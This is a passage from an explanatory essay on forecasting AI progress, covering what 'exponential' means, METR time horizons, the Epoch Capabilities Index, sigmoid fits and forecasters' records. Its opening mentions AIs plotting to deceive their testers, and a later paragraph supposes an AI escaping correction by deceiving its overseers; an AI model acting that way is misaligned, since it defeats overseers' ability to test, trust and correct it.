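Slow progress might also make people careless. *The Problem* warns that the first AIs to try something dangerous, such as plotting to deceive their testers, are bad at it, so some observers decide too soon that the behaviour is harmless. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares gradual progress to boiling a frog, because people may never agree that something serious is happening if each step is modest. A pause can have a similar effect. Bostrom notes that if one comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it.

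Complacency would have to be severe to cancel the benefit of going slowly. In the model's second row, the slow path ends with a gap of 400 and the fast path with 700. The slow path would also end at 700 if slow progress made people neglect oversight so much that it gained 2.5 points a month instead of 10, a drop of three-quarters. That could happen, particularly if oversight depends on public money and nothing has gone badly wrong for years. But it isn't clear that slow progress makes people less alert overall, since several years alongside human-level AI could also warn them of the danger. To make such a warning harder to ignore, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests agreeing in advance on a trigger point, such as the moment when AIs have automated half the work of machine learning researchers.

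## What "exponential" means and why the unit matters

The model of gap and speed assigned each AI a monthly gain in points, which assumes that ability can be measured in equal steps. Nobody has such a scale for general ability. People can often tell without one that a new AI is more capable than an old one. But calling the growth exponential means comparing the size of each step with the size of the last, and the result depends on the unit.

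### Four kinds of growth

*Linear growth* adds the same amount in each period. A quantity that starts at x₀ and gains b a year will, after t years, be

x = x₀ + bt

If the quantity instead grows exponentially, doubling every d years, then

x = x₀ × 2^(t/d)

Many formulas produce superexponential growth, with its shrinking doubling time, and one of the simplest is

x = x₀ × 2^(ct²)

where a larger c makes the doubling time shrink faster. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, gives the example of a monthly growth rate that climbs from 10% to 20% to 30%. If that pattern continued, the quantity would overtake every exponential but would still be finite on any given date. Some other superexponential curves do shoot up to infinity at a particular moment, at least on paper.

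A *sigmoid* is an S-shaped curve that looks exponential at first, then slows and levels off. The usual example is the logistic curve,

x = K / (1 + e^(–k(t – m)))

where K is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate, and m is the time at which x reaches half of K.

All four quantities in the table start at 1. The linear one gains 1 a year, and the exponential one doubles every year. The superexponential one has c = 1/4, and the logistic one nearly doubles each year at first but has a ceiling of 100.

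| Year | Linear | Exponential | Superexponential | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 14 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | 512 | 39 |
| 8 | 9 | 256 | 65,536 | 72 |

In year 2, the superexponential curve is the lowest of the four. Until year 4, the logistic curve is so close to the exponential that they would be hard to tell apart in slightly noisy data.

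People often use "exponential" to mean "very fast", but its exact meaning doesn't depend on speed. Savings that earn 1% a year grow exponentially and take 70 years to double. A factory that makes a million chips a day adds to the world's stock quickly, but its total output grows linearly. Comparing last year's AI score with this year's can't show that growth is exponential either, because curves of all four kinds can pass through the same two points.

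### Capability has no natural unit

Converting metres to feet multiplies every length by the same number, so a plant that doubles in height does so in either unit. But whether a temperature doubles depends on the unit. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius doubles the number, while the same rise in Fahrenheit, from 50 to 68, increases it by 36%.

*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the standard classification of scales to AI. On an *ordinal* scale, such as finishing places in a race, only the order means anything. On an *interval* scale, such as Celsius, equal differences also represent equal amounts, but the zero is arbitrary. A *ratio* scale, such as length, has a true zero as well, so one thing can be twice as long as another. Calling growth linear requires at least an interval scale, and calling it exponential in the exact sense requires a ratio scale.

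Most AI test scores don't show how much better one model is than another. A model that solves 60% of a set of mathematics problems is probably better at mathematics than one that solves 40%, but it isn't one and a half times as good. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* makes this point about FrontierMath, a collection of 300 hard problems. A new model that solves 60 more of them than the last one scores 20 percentage points higher. That could reflect a broad improvement in mathematics, or the 60 problems could be so similar that a single new skill was enough to solve them all. The post recommends using such scores to rank models, but not interpreting the shape of the curve.

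Even in chess, where ratings are well tested, whether progress is linear or exponential depends on the unit. In the Elo formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. A program that gains 50 points a year improves linearly in Elo, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow by a third each year and double about every 2.4 years. Ord notes that researchers sometimes describe progress in chess as merely linear, unlike progress elsewhere, though they could equally have called it exponential.

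### One set of systems on three charts

Suppose that an AI's time horizon, the length of task it has a 50% chance of completing, doubles every seven months. The table shows 42 months of this progress in three units. The first is the horizon itself. The second is its base-2 logarithm, which counts the doublings since the start. The third is the chance that the AI completes a particular eight-hour task, assuming that each doubling adds 1 to the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

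| Month | Time horizon (hours) | Doublings so far | Chance of finishing an 8-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5% |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 12% |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| 21 | 8 | 3 | 50% |
| 28 | 16 | 4 | 73% |
| 35 | 32 | 5 | 88% |
| 42 | 64 | 6 | 95% |

The three columns of results describe the same systems, but the first is exponential, the second is linear and the third is S-shaped. Without making any arithmetic mistakes, a reader looking at the last seven months would see the largest gain so far in the first column, steady progress in the second and progress running out in the third.

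The assumed slope is a little too steep. In METR's data, the tasks that models complete 80% of the time are about a fifth as long as those they complete half the time, which implies that each doubling adds about 0.6 to the log-odds. At that rate, the chance follows a gentler S-curve, rising from 14% to 50% to 86% over six doublings.

The unit should suit the question. Someone deciding whether to give an AI an eight-hour job needs the third column, and someone wondering when AIs will manage month-long projects needs the first. Neither column measures capability itself.

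### How METR builds a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon because no ordinary benchmark covers many years of progress. Models fail nearly all the tasks at first and soon pass nearly all of them. In the AXRP podcast episode *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein, a METR researcher, adds that models could already answer olympiad questions that almost no one can, yet still failed at fairly simple tasks. He hoped that a task's length would capture something like the number of actions it requires, regardless of the expertise needed.

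In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) began with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files probably contains a password, took people a few seconds. A typical one-hour task was to write a program that converts data from one format to another, and an eight-hour task was to greatly speed up a tool for testing financial trades.

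Skilled professionals first attempt the tasks against the clock. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate the result. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. Each AI then tries every task several times, and a program scores the attempts. Finally, METR fits a curve for each AI that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

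ln(p / (1 – p)) = α – β × log₂(t)

A higher α means a more capable AI, and β is how quickly its chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length that makes the left side zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. With t in minutes, α = 6 and β = 1, the horizon is 2⁶, or 64 minutes, and the same AI has a 73% chance of completing a 32-minute task.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is how long the tasks take a person, and the AI usually finishes much faster. The AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that an agent running on GPT-5, with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

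Kwa and colleagues fitted these curves without using the AIs' release dates. When they plotted the horizons against those dates, they found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The exponential shape was therefore a finding rather than an assumption of their method.

The hour estimates are much less certain than the trend. In a note for METR, Thomas Kwa writes that the original estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under two hours to over twenty. Horizons also vary greatly with the kind of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. They depend on which people are timed, too, since contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code when Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming jobs.

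Some of these problems don't affect the trend. If every human time were five times too long, every horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. But an error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the doubling time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the other 26.

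The same update shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the trend. After METR expanded the collection to 228 tasks, the estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The new figure is within the old margin of error, but the difference came from changing the test, since the AIs were largely the same.

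### Equal multiples, unequal gains

METR's curve is based on the assumption that each doubling of the time a person needs for a task makes it harder for an AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this by fitting a more flexible curve to METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for an AI than one that takes three.

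Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted success on tasks held back from the fitting better than straight lines did, on all twelve measures. The correction matters most for GPT-4-era AIs, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. An AI in that range could lengthen its horizon a lot by getting only slightly better.

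Nguyen and Fithian object to treating equal multiples of the horizon as equal gains in ability, though they do not dispute that the horizons grew exponentially. They also estimated each AI's ability without converting it into human time, and found that it matched the logarithm of METR's horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit). On this measure, ability rose roughly in a straight line while the horizon kept doubling.

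The flat stretch is short and lies well below the horizons of current AIs, so it has little effect on METR's recent results. But there may be others among longer tasks. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and nobody knows whether difficulty keeps rising steadily with human time for tasks that take weeks. If difficulty barely rises in that range, horizons could grow rapidly with little change in ability, and if it rises steeply, they could stall even as the AIs improve.

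### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids human time altogether. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it, which places AI models and benchmarks on one scale. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C – D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply that benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they never took the same test, provided that other models link their tests together.

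As with METR's method, the fit ignores release dates. But the capability of the best models rose in a straight line, by about 0.55 units a year. Ho and colleagues then compared their scores with METR's horizons and found that

time horizon = e^(3.69C – 4.58)

fitted well, with an R² of 0.85. Adding 0.55 to C multiplies the horizon by 7.6, so the same year of progress is one more step up a straight line on one chart and nearly three doublings on the other. The two measures agree about what happened to a large extent, and the curves look different mainly because one is roughly the logarithm of the other.

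Epoch AI describes the published index as linear, meaning that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The zero and the size of a point are arbitrary, because Epoch fixed them by choosing to set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. GPT-6 Astra's score of 166 is 11% higher than GPT-5's, but if Epoch had chosen 30 and 50 instead, Astra would have scored 66 and the difference would have been 32%. Percentages on this scale are therefore meaningless, and so is the question of whether the index itself grows exponentially.

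The claim that equal steps represent equal gains is more reasonable, but it isn't certain, because the spacing depends on the S-shaped function that Ho and colleagues chose. Another function could stretch some parts of the scale and compress others while keeping the models in much the same order. Nguyen and Fithian see a trade-off between the two measures. Epoch's index can draw on many more benchmarks because it isn't tied to anything outside them, but that also makes it harder to interpret, since most people have some idea of what an eight-hour task involves but not of what 166 points means.

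### "Over 1000 times as capable"

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the unit and treats growth in task length as growth in capability. It starts from the finding that the length of tasks that models complete with 80% success doubles every seven months. That is a factor of 3.3 a year, which the paper describes as AI becoming over three times more capable each year. Six years contain just over ten doublings, so the paper concludes that in six years AI systems will be "over 1000 times as capable as they are today".

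The arithmetic is correct. Ten doublings give a factor of 1,024, and six full years give about 1,250. If the trend continues, an AI that now completes ten-minute tasks with 80% success would in six years complete tasks of about 200 hours, or five working weeks, with the same success. This forecast about METR's kind of task is clear, testable and startling.

An AI that can do tasks 1,000 times as long is 1,000 times as capable only if capability is proportional to task length. If capability grew with the square root of task length, it would still grow exponentially, but by a factor of 32 over ten doublings of task length. If it grew with the square, the factor would be about a million. The same forecast sounds far tamer on Epoch's index. A doubling of METR's horizon was worth roughly 5 points when the index launched, so ten doublings would be a gain of about 50 points, or two and a half times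 the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5.

The figure could also be too low for some purposes. Someone who can complete a 40-hour project can do tasks 1,000 times as long as someone whose limit is two and a half minutes, yet an employer might well pay the first a full salary and the second nothing. The figure is far too high for other purposes. METR's Kwa warns that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the share of work that AI can automate. Even if an AI needs help half as often, its failures on longer tasks may be more complicated and take people longer to fix.

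O'Neill and colleagues add that it "remains to be seen" whether the trend applies to real-world tasks. This is a sensible caution about which tasks the forecast covers, but it doesn't solve the problem with the unit, because the number would still measure task length even if the trend held for every task in the economy.

The far end of the scale has a similar problem. Ord compares the time horizon to an engineer's "mean time between failures". A machine that never fails has an infinite mean time between failures, but its reliability is only 100%. Likewise, an AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's collection, but it might still be bad at learning from experience or at anything else the tasks don't test.

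### Inputs and outputs

"Exponential" is a more precise term for growth in computing power and investment. Computing power is a count of operations, with a true zero, so the word has its exact meaning, as it does for investment in dollars. O'Neill and colleagues report that the computing power used to train leading models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024.

But these are inputs, and their growth doesn't determine how fast capability grows. Suppose that computing power doubles every six months and each doubling adds two points to some index of capability. After five years, developers are using 1,024 times as much computing power and have gained 20 points. That could be called steady progress or a very poor result for so much computing power, but both descriptions depend on the index. If developers measured task length instead, and it doubled every seven months, it would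 have grown about 380-fold, much closer to the growth in computing power. Neither comparison shows how much of the gain came from computing power, because developers were also finding better algorithms.

Researchers can avoid the unit problem by holding the output fixed and measuring the resources needed to produce it. O'Neill and colleagues cite a finding that the smallest model able to solve a given difficult challenge has halved in size about every three months. Size has a natural unit, so nobody needs to decide how much harder one challenge is than another. But the finding covers only the abilities researchers chose to hold fixed, and it doesn't measure how far the best models have moved beyond them.

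### In defence of the word

People who use "exponential" as a warning have a good reason. We tend to expect the next few years to bring as much change as the last few, but under exponential growth, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. O'Neill and colleagues quote the physicist Albert Bartlett, who thought failing to understand exponential growth was humanity's greatest shortcoming.

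The bacteria that Yudkowsky and Soares use as a comparison show how wrong this expectation can be. Suppose the bacteria double every hour and fill their dish after 48 hours. They cover a tenth of one percent of it at hour 38, about 3% at hour 43, and half at hour 47. Someone who sees at hour 43 that coverage grew by about 1.6 percentage points in the past hour might conclude that the dish will take another 62 hours to fill, when it will take only five.

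The same mistake is possible with AI. Suppose the time horizon has grown from four hours to eight in the past seven months, and we want to know when it will reach 1,000 hours. Someone who expects it to gain another four hours every seven months would predict about 145 years, while someone who expects it to keep doubling would predict about four. For a government deciding how urgently to prepare, that difference matters far more than the details of measurement theory.

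The second forecast doesn't depend on the unit either. Counted in doublings, the horizon has to go from 3 to about 10 at a rate of one every seven months, which also takes about four years. The person who said 145 years went wrong by drawing a straight line through a quantity that was doubling. Calling the growth "exponential" helps prevent that mistake, but it does assume that the trend will last. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) disputes that assumption (see "How well exponential forecasts of AI have held up").

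The comparison with bacteria is also weak because nobody knows at what time horizon, if any, an AI could escape correction. The size of a dish can be measured in the same unit as the bacteria's growth, so anyone who knows the doubling time can work out when they will fill it. But an AI with a modest time horizon on software tasks could escape correction if it were unusually good at deceiving its overseers, and another with a horizon of months could still be easy to switch off.

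## How well exponential forecasts of AI have held up

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon and forecast that, if horizons kept doubling every seven months, AI systems would within five years be able to do many software tasks that take people a month. METR has measured many more models since then, and horizons have grown faster than the forecast assumed. But the estimates have also become much less certain, and we can learn little from them about work that a computer can't score.

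### The record

In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend with its larger collection of tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was 196 days, the same as before. METR had not retested the oldest models, so this figure combines their old scores with new scores for the later ones. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days (95% interval 107 to 161), and for those released since 2024 it was 89 days.

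| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
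| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (date of estimate) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The top of GPT-5's interval is about four times the bottom, while the top of Opus 4.6's is twelve times the bottom. The newest models succeed at nearly every task in the collection, so a handful of long tasks determine their scores. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

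METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. The full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer tasks than the old collection. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

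We can check METR's January trends against that result by running each of them forward to November 2026.

| Doubling time | Period it comes from | Forecast starting from GPT-5 | Forecast starting from Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | 19 hours | 19 hours |
| 131 days | since 2023 | 43 hours | 36 hours |
| 89 days | since 2024 | 139 hours | 89 hours |

If a working week is 40 hours, the middle trend matched very well. The long-run trend was too slow by half, and the newest one was too fast by a factor of two or three. So someone who forecast exponential growth in January could have been badly wrong, depending on which years they used to estimate the rate. The middle trend's accuracy is also partly luck, since both starting points are uncertain by a factor of about two and the tasks have changed.

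The November update also included tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are single measurements, so they can't show how fast ability at such tasks is growing. But the record of exponential progress comes almost entirely from tasks with a checkable answer.

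### Doubling times are firmer than horizons

Any one horizon depends heavily on choices that reasonable people could make differently. In March 2026, METR published an analysis of how much these choices mattered, mostly using Opus 4.6. Excluding public tasks cut the model's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, largely because it had done so well on a few public research-engineering tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on those tasks. Other sensible ways of fitting the curve lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%.

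In one test, the analyst altered the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change improved its results. The real model sometimes fails very easy tasks, and METR's formula can only fit those failures by making the whole curve shallower, which also raises the predicted success rate on very long tasks.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the doubling time while allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they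 are, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one.

A firm trend on METR's tasks may still be a poor guide to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best AIs of September 2026, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, which Naam puts at 133 times OpenAI's central estimate of about 12 minutes on real work.

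If real work were harder by a constant factor, the doubling time would be the same and the predicted results would only arrive later. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of about a year and a half at the recent pace. But Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predict. This slower growth is a more serious objection than the gap, though four months is a short period. The 26.7-hour figure is also a conversion from Epoch's index, not a METR measurement.

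### The sigmoid of February 2026

Ge and colleagues made the best-known attempt to show that the trend was already slowing. They fitted a sigmoid to METR's figures for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). Its turning point, where growth stops speeding up and starts to slow, fell on June 6, 2025, eight months before their paper appeared. Kwa and colleagues had earlier fitted a sigmoid too, and found a turning point far in the future.

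The new curve fitted the data more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. METR's figures are in minutes, so these errors correspond to typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes.

This comparison favours the sigmoid because squared errors in minutes give nearly all the weight to the largest horizons. Suppose a model's horizon is 5 minutes and a curve puts it at 10. The curve is wrong by a factor of two, but the squared error is only 25. If another model's horizon is 170 minutes and the curve is 10% too low, the squared error is 289. A curve can therefore score well by fitting the last few models closely, even if it fits the first ten badly. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a factor-of-two error counts the same for every model.

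Ge and colleagues fitted their sigmoid to minimize the error in minutes, then compared it on that same error with METR's exponential curve, which had been chosen for a different purpose. The sigmoid also has three adjustable numbers, while the exponential has two. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and another of their results shows how unfair it can be. They tried a more complicated exponential model that could have matched METR's curve almost exactly with one term close to zero. Its error was 2,875, more than eight times that of METR's curve, apparently because they had fitted it to success on individual tasks rather than to the horizons.

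A sigmoid's ceiling is also very hard to estimate from early data. In the logistic formula given earlier, when t is well before the turning point m, the curve is nearly

x ≈ K × e^(–km) × e^(kt)

The early part of a logistic curve is nearly an exponential, whose height depends on both the ceiling K and the turning point m. Doubling K and moving m one doubling time later leaves that exponential unchanged. Suppose an exponential trend has reached 5 hours. A logistic curve that began the same way would be at 4.76 hours if its ceiling were 100 hours, and at 4.98 if its ceiling were 1,000. Those two values differ by less than 5%, while METR's interval for Opus 4.5 ran from about half the estimate to more than twice the estimate. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting a logistic curve. It is also a reason not to treat a good exponential fit as evidence that there is no ceiling.

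### Why progress might come in waves

Ge and colleagues also make a theoretical argument that is better than their curve. They suggest that AI's overall ability is a product of several technologies, each following its own sigmoid. Bigger models and more training data drove the first wave of growth. As that wave slowed, developers began training models to reason step by step, which drove a second. In their fit to METR's data, the turning point comes in November 2024 for basic ability and in June 2026 for reasoning. Progress would then level off without another breakthrough of the same size.

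They support this with a theorem about k sigmoids multiplied together, with turning points evenly spaced at a distance α:

f(x) = σ(x – α) × σ(x – 2α) × … × σ(x – kα)

Before the first turning point, f grows like e^(kx), which is exponential. After the last one, it is nearly flat. In between, it is roughly

exp(–(α/2) × (k – x/α)²)

The growth rate in this middle stretch is k – x/α, so it falls steadily from k to zero. Ge and colleagues describe the stretch as exponential growth that continues until the final turning point, with a shrinking base, but a shrinking base means that growth is already slowing.

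Suppose three technologies each double every 12 months in their early phase. Their product doubles every 4 months while all three are growing, every 6 months once the first has flattened, and every 12 months once only one is still growing. Someone with noisy data might well call the whole period exponential, even though the doubling time tripled.

METR's doubling times have instead shortened, from about seven months to about four. This can't happen under the theorem, which assumes that all technologies are present from the start and grow equally fast at first. It can happen if a technology arrives later and grows faster, and the model that Ge and colleagues fitted to the data allows for one. Part of the change may also come from the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, which models could cross quickly after GPT-4. But that stretch can't explain why horizons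 of many hours have kept doubling about as fast.

### What later models did to the curve

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its turning point. On METR's original tasks, the best models from around June 2025 had horizons of 94 to 109 minutes, so the simple sigmoid implies a ceiling of a little over three hours.

METR measured Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes in December 2025, two months before the paper came out, but the paper's list of models ends just before it. That estimate was too uncertain to refute the curve by itself. Opus 4.6 then reached about 12 hours in the same month the paper came out. METR's revised tasks had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage would bring it to just over five hours, still below the bottom of Opus 4.6's interval. The bottom of Claude Mythos Preview's interval is higher still, at 8.5 hours.

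The two-wave model held up longer because its forecast stayed close to METR's old exponential until July 2026 and only then levelled off. METR's November results are evidence against it too, since horizons were still doubling every few months.

Ge and colleagues didn't claim that their forecast was rigorous. They wrote that continued exponential growth was plausible and that later data should decide between the models. So far, later data has contradicted their curve, but they were right that the data from early 2026 couldn't rule out a plateau.

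### How the forecasters did

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, has forecast both too low and too high within a year. In January 2026, Cotra expected the best horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, with a middle range of 15 to 40. Seven weeks later, in the Planned Obsolescence post *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) withdrew this forecast because Opus 4.6 had reached 12 hours by February. Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's collection that would take people more than eight hours. Cotra's new guess was more than 100 hours by the end of the year. If the best models now manage about a working week, the first forecast was too low and the second looks too high.

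Cotra also gave a reason why forecasts in hours may soon become less meaningful. A one-hour debugging job can't usefully be split among several people, but a team can divide a year-long software project into pieces of a few weeks. If AIs could reliably do the pieces and keep good records, they might suddenly complete projects of almost any length. The measured horizon would then rise sharply without a matching rise in ability. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on long projects benefit from understanding the whole, and dividing up the work well is itself a long task.

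Forecasts of sudden acceleration have failed too. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had seen reasonable arguments that much larger training runs would bring horizons to 8 hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of a little over two hours. Horizons had been doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than before, but had made no great jump.

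Cautious forecasts have also been too low. The original seven-month trend implied a horizon of about 19 hours by November 2026, roughly half of what the best models reached, and the simple sigmoid was too low within weeks. Cotra set the January forecast above the long-run trend in case progress had sped up, but still gave only a 20% chance of a horizon over 40 hours by the end of the year.

A forecast that was too low doesn't show that the forecaster expected the wrong kind of curve. They may have expected a plateau, or exponential growth at too slow a rate. The low forecasts also cover much the same period, so a single burst of unusually fast progress could have made them all wrong.

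### How long should an unexplained trend last?

In a reply on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the sigmoid paper first place in a mock hall of fame for forecasts that a trend was about to flatten. Second place goes to energy forecasters who predicted year after year that solar power's growth would level off, even as it continued. Third place goes to the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates, which repeatedly showed the decline easing when it didn't.

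Alexander chose these examples because they failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. He also describes a trend that did flatten, the rise in aircraft speed. Aircraft got faster through three or four generations of engines, each taking over when the last reached its limits, so the rise would have seemed to be ending several times before it did. The record then stayed at about 3,500 kilometres an hour because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation of engines.

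For trends that nobody understands, Alexander recommends a rule known as Lindy's Law, by which a process should be expected to last about as long again as it already has. The reasoning starts from the idea that we are looking at the trend at a random moment in its life. If it has lasted *a* years so far, it will last at least *s* more only if we are in the first a/(a + s) of its life. For a random moment, the chance of that is a/(a + s). The chance that the trend ends within s years is therefore

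s / (a + s)

Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, so a is 7. The chance that it ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. The chance that it ends within seven years is 7/14, or 50%, which is why the rule gives an estimate of another seven years.

Seven years is the median, though Alexander's post also describes it as how long the trend should continue "on average". The mean is infinite because very long continuations are likely enough to push the average up without limit. Under the rule, the trend has a one in ten chance of lasting another 63 years and a one in a hundred chance of lasting another 693.

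They also show that we aren't as ignorant as the rule assumes. At one doubling every seven months, 63 years would bring 108 doublings and turn a one-hour horizon into about 3 × 10³² hours, billions of billions of times the age of the universe. Nobody gives that the one in ten chance the rule does, though the rule may be reasonable for the next few years.

The estimated chance that the trend will change in the next few years depends on when it began. Alexander says to count from its last change. Horizons seem to have started growing faster around 2024, and counting about two years from then gives a 50% chance of a change within the next two. Someone who dates AI's rise to the neural networks of 2012 would count 14 years and get a 12.5% chance over the same period.

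We probably aren't looking at the trend at a random moment, either, because people write about a trend when it has become dramatic, which may often be late in its life. The rule also gives the chance of any change in the trend, including faster growth, so even if 22% is right, the chance of a plateau within two years is lower.

Alexander offers the rule only as a fallback for people who don't trust detailed models of AI progress. It is most useful for putting the burden of proof on anyone who says that growth will stop before some worrying level. They should explain what will stop it, and "all exponentials end" isn't an explanation, because it gives no date.

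### If computing power grows more slowly

The most obvious candidate is computing power. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled how time horizons would change if developers' computing power grew more slowly. In their model, horizons depend on computing power and algorithms, and researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also take computing power. Because horizons and computing power both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing power grew half as fast, horizons would too.

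Whitfill and colleagues tested part of this on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but use the same algorithms. Within each family, ten times the computing power made the horizon nearly three times as long. The relationship was close to a straight line on logarithmic scales, but it levelled off somewhat among the largest models, and two families are a small sample.

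They then used OpenAI's projections of its spending, in which computing power grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. If the old trend continued, AIs would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029. With the slowdown, they would reach it in 2033. The delay for an 80% success rate is seven years, because that standard takes longer to reach and more of the progress toward it would have to happen during the slowdown.

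These dates already look late, because they assume that task length starts out doubling every seven months. Going from tasks that take a working week to ones that take a working month requires about two doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, AIs would reach month-long tasks in the middle of 2027, before the slowdown begins. Slower growth in computing power could still delay AIs' progress to much longer tasks.

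The faster pace is also a problem for the exponential model itself. An early 2026 post, *METR Time Horizons*, points out that horizons used to grow about threefold a year, roughly in step with computing power, but grew about tenfold a year in 2024 and 2025 without a matching rise in computing power. It attributes this to reinforcement learning, in which an AI practises tasks and gets a score. This started as a small part of training, so developers could multiply it many times without adding much to the total computing power they used. They can't keep doing that once it takes up a large share, and the post's best guess was that growth would start to slow in 2026 and return to seven-month doublings in 2027.

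METR's November figure shows little sign of the first half of that forecast, and the second half can't be checked yet. If the explanation is right, the recent pace was a one-time gain and proportionality may return. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that computing power, not the supply of researchers, limits progress on algorithms. That assumption rules out AI speeding up AI research enough to make up for a shortage of chips (see "How feedback and thresholds break a simple growth curve").

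## How feedback and thresholds break a simple growth curve

Extending an exponential trend assumes that whatever drove past progress will keep driving it in the same way. Until recently, human researchers and a growing stock of chips drove nearly all AI progress. AI systems now do part of the research, so better AI can help produce better AI, which may change the growth rate. Even if the trend holds, a small rise in ability could have far larger effects than earlier rises of the same size.

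### Returns to research effort

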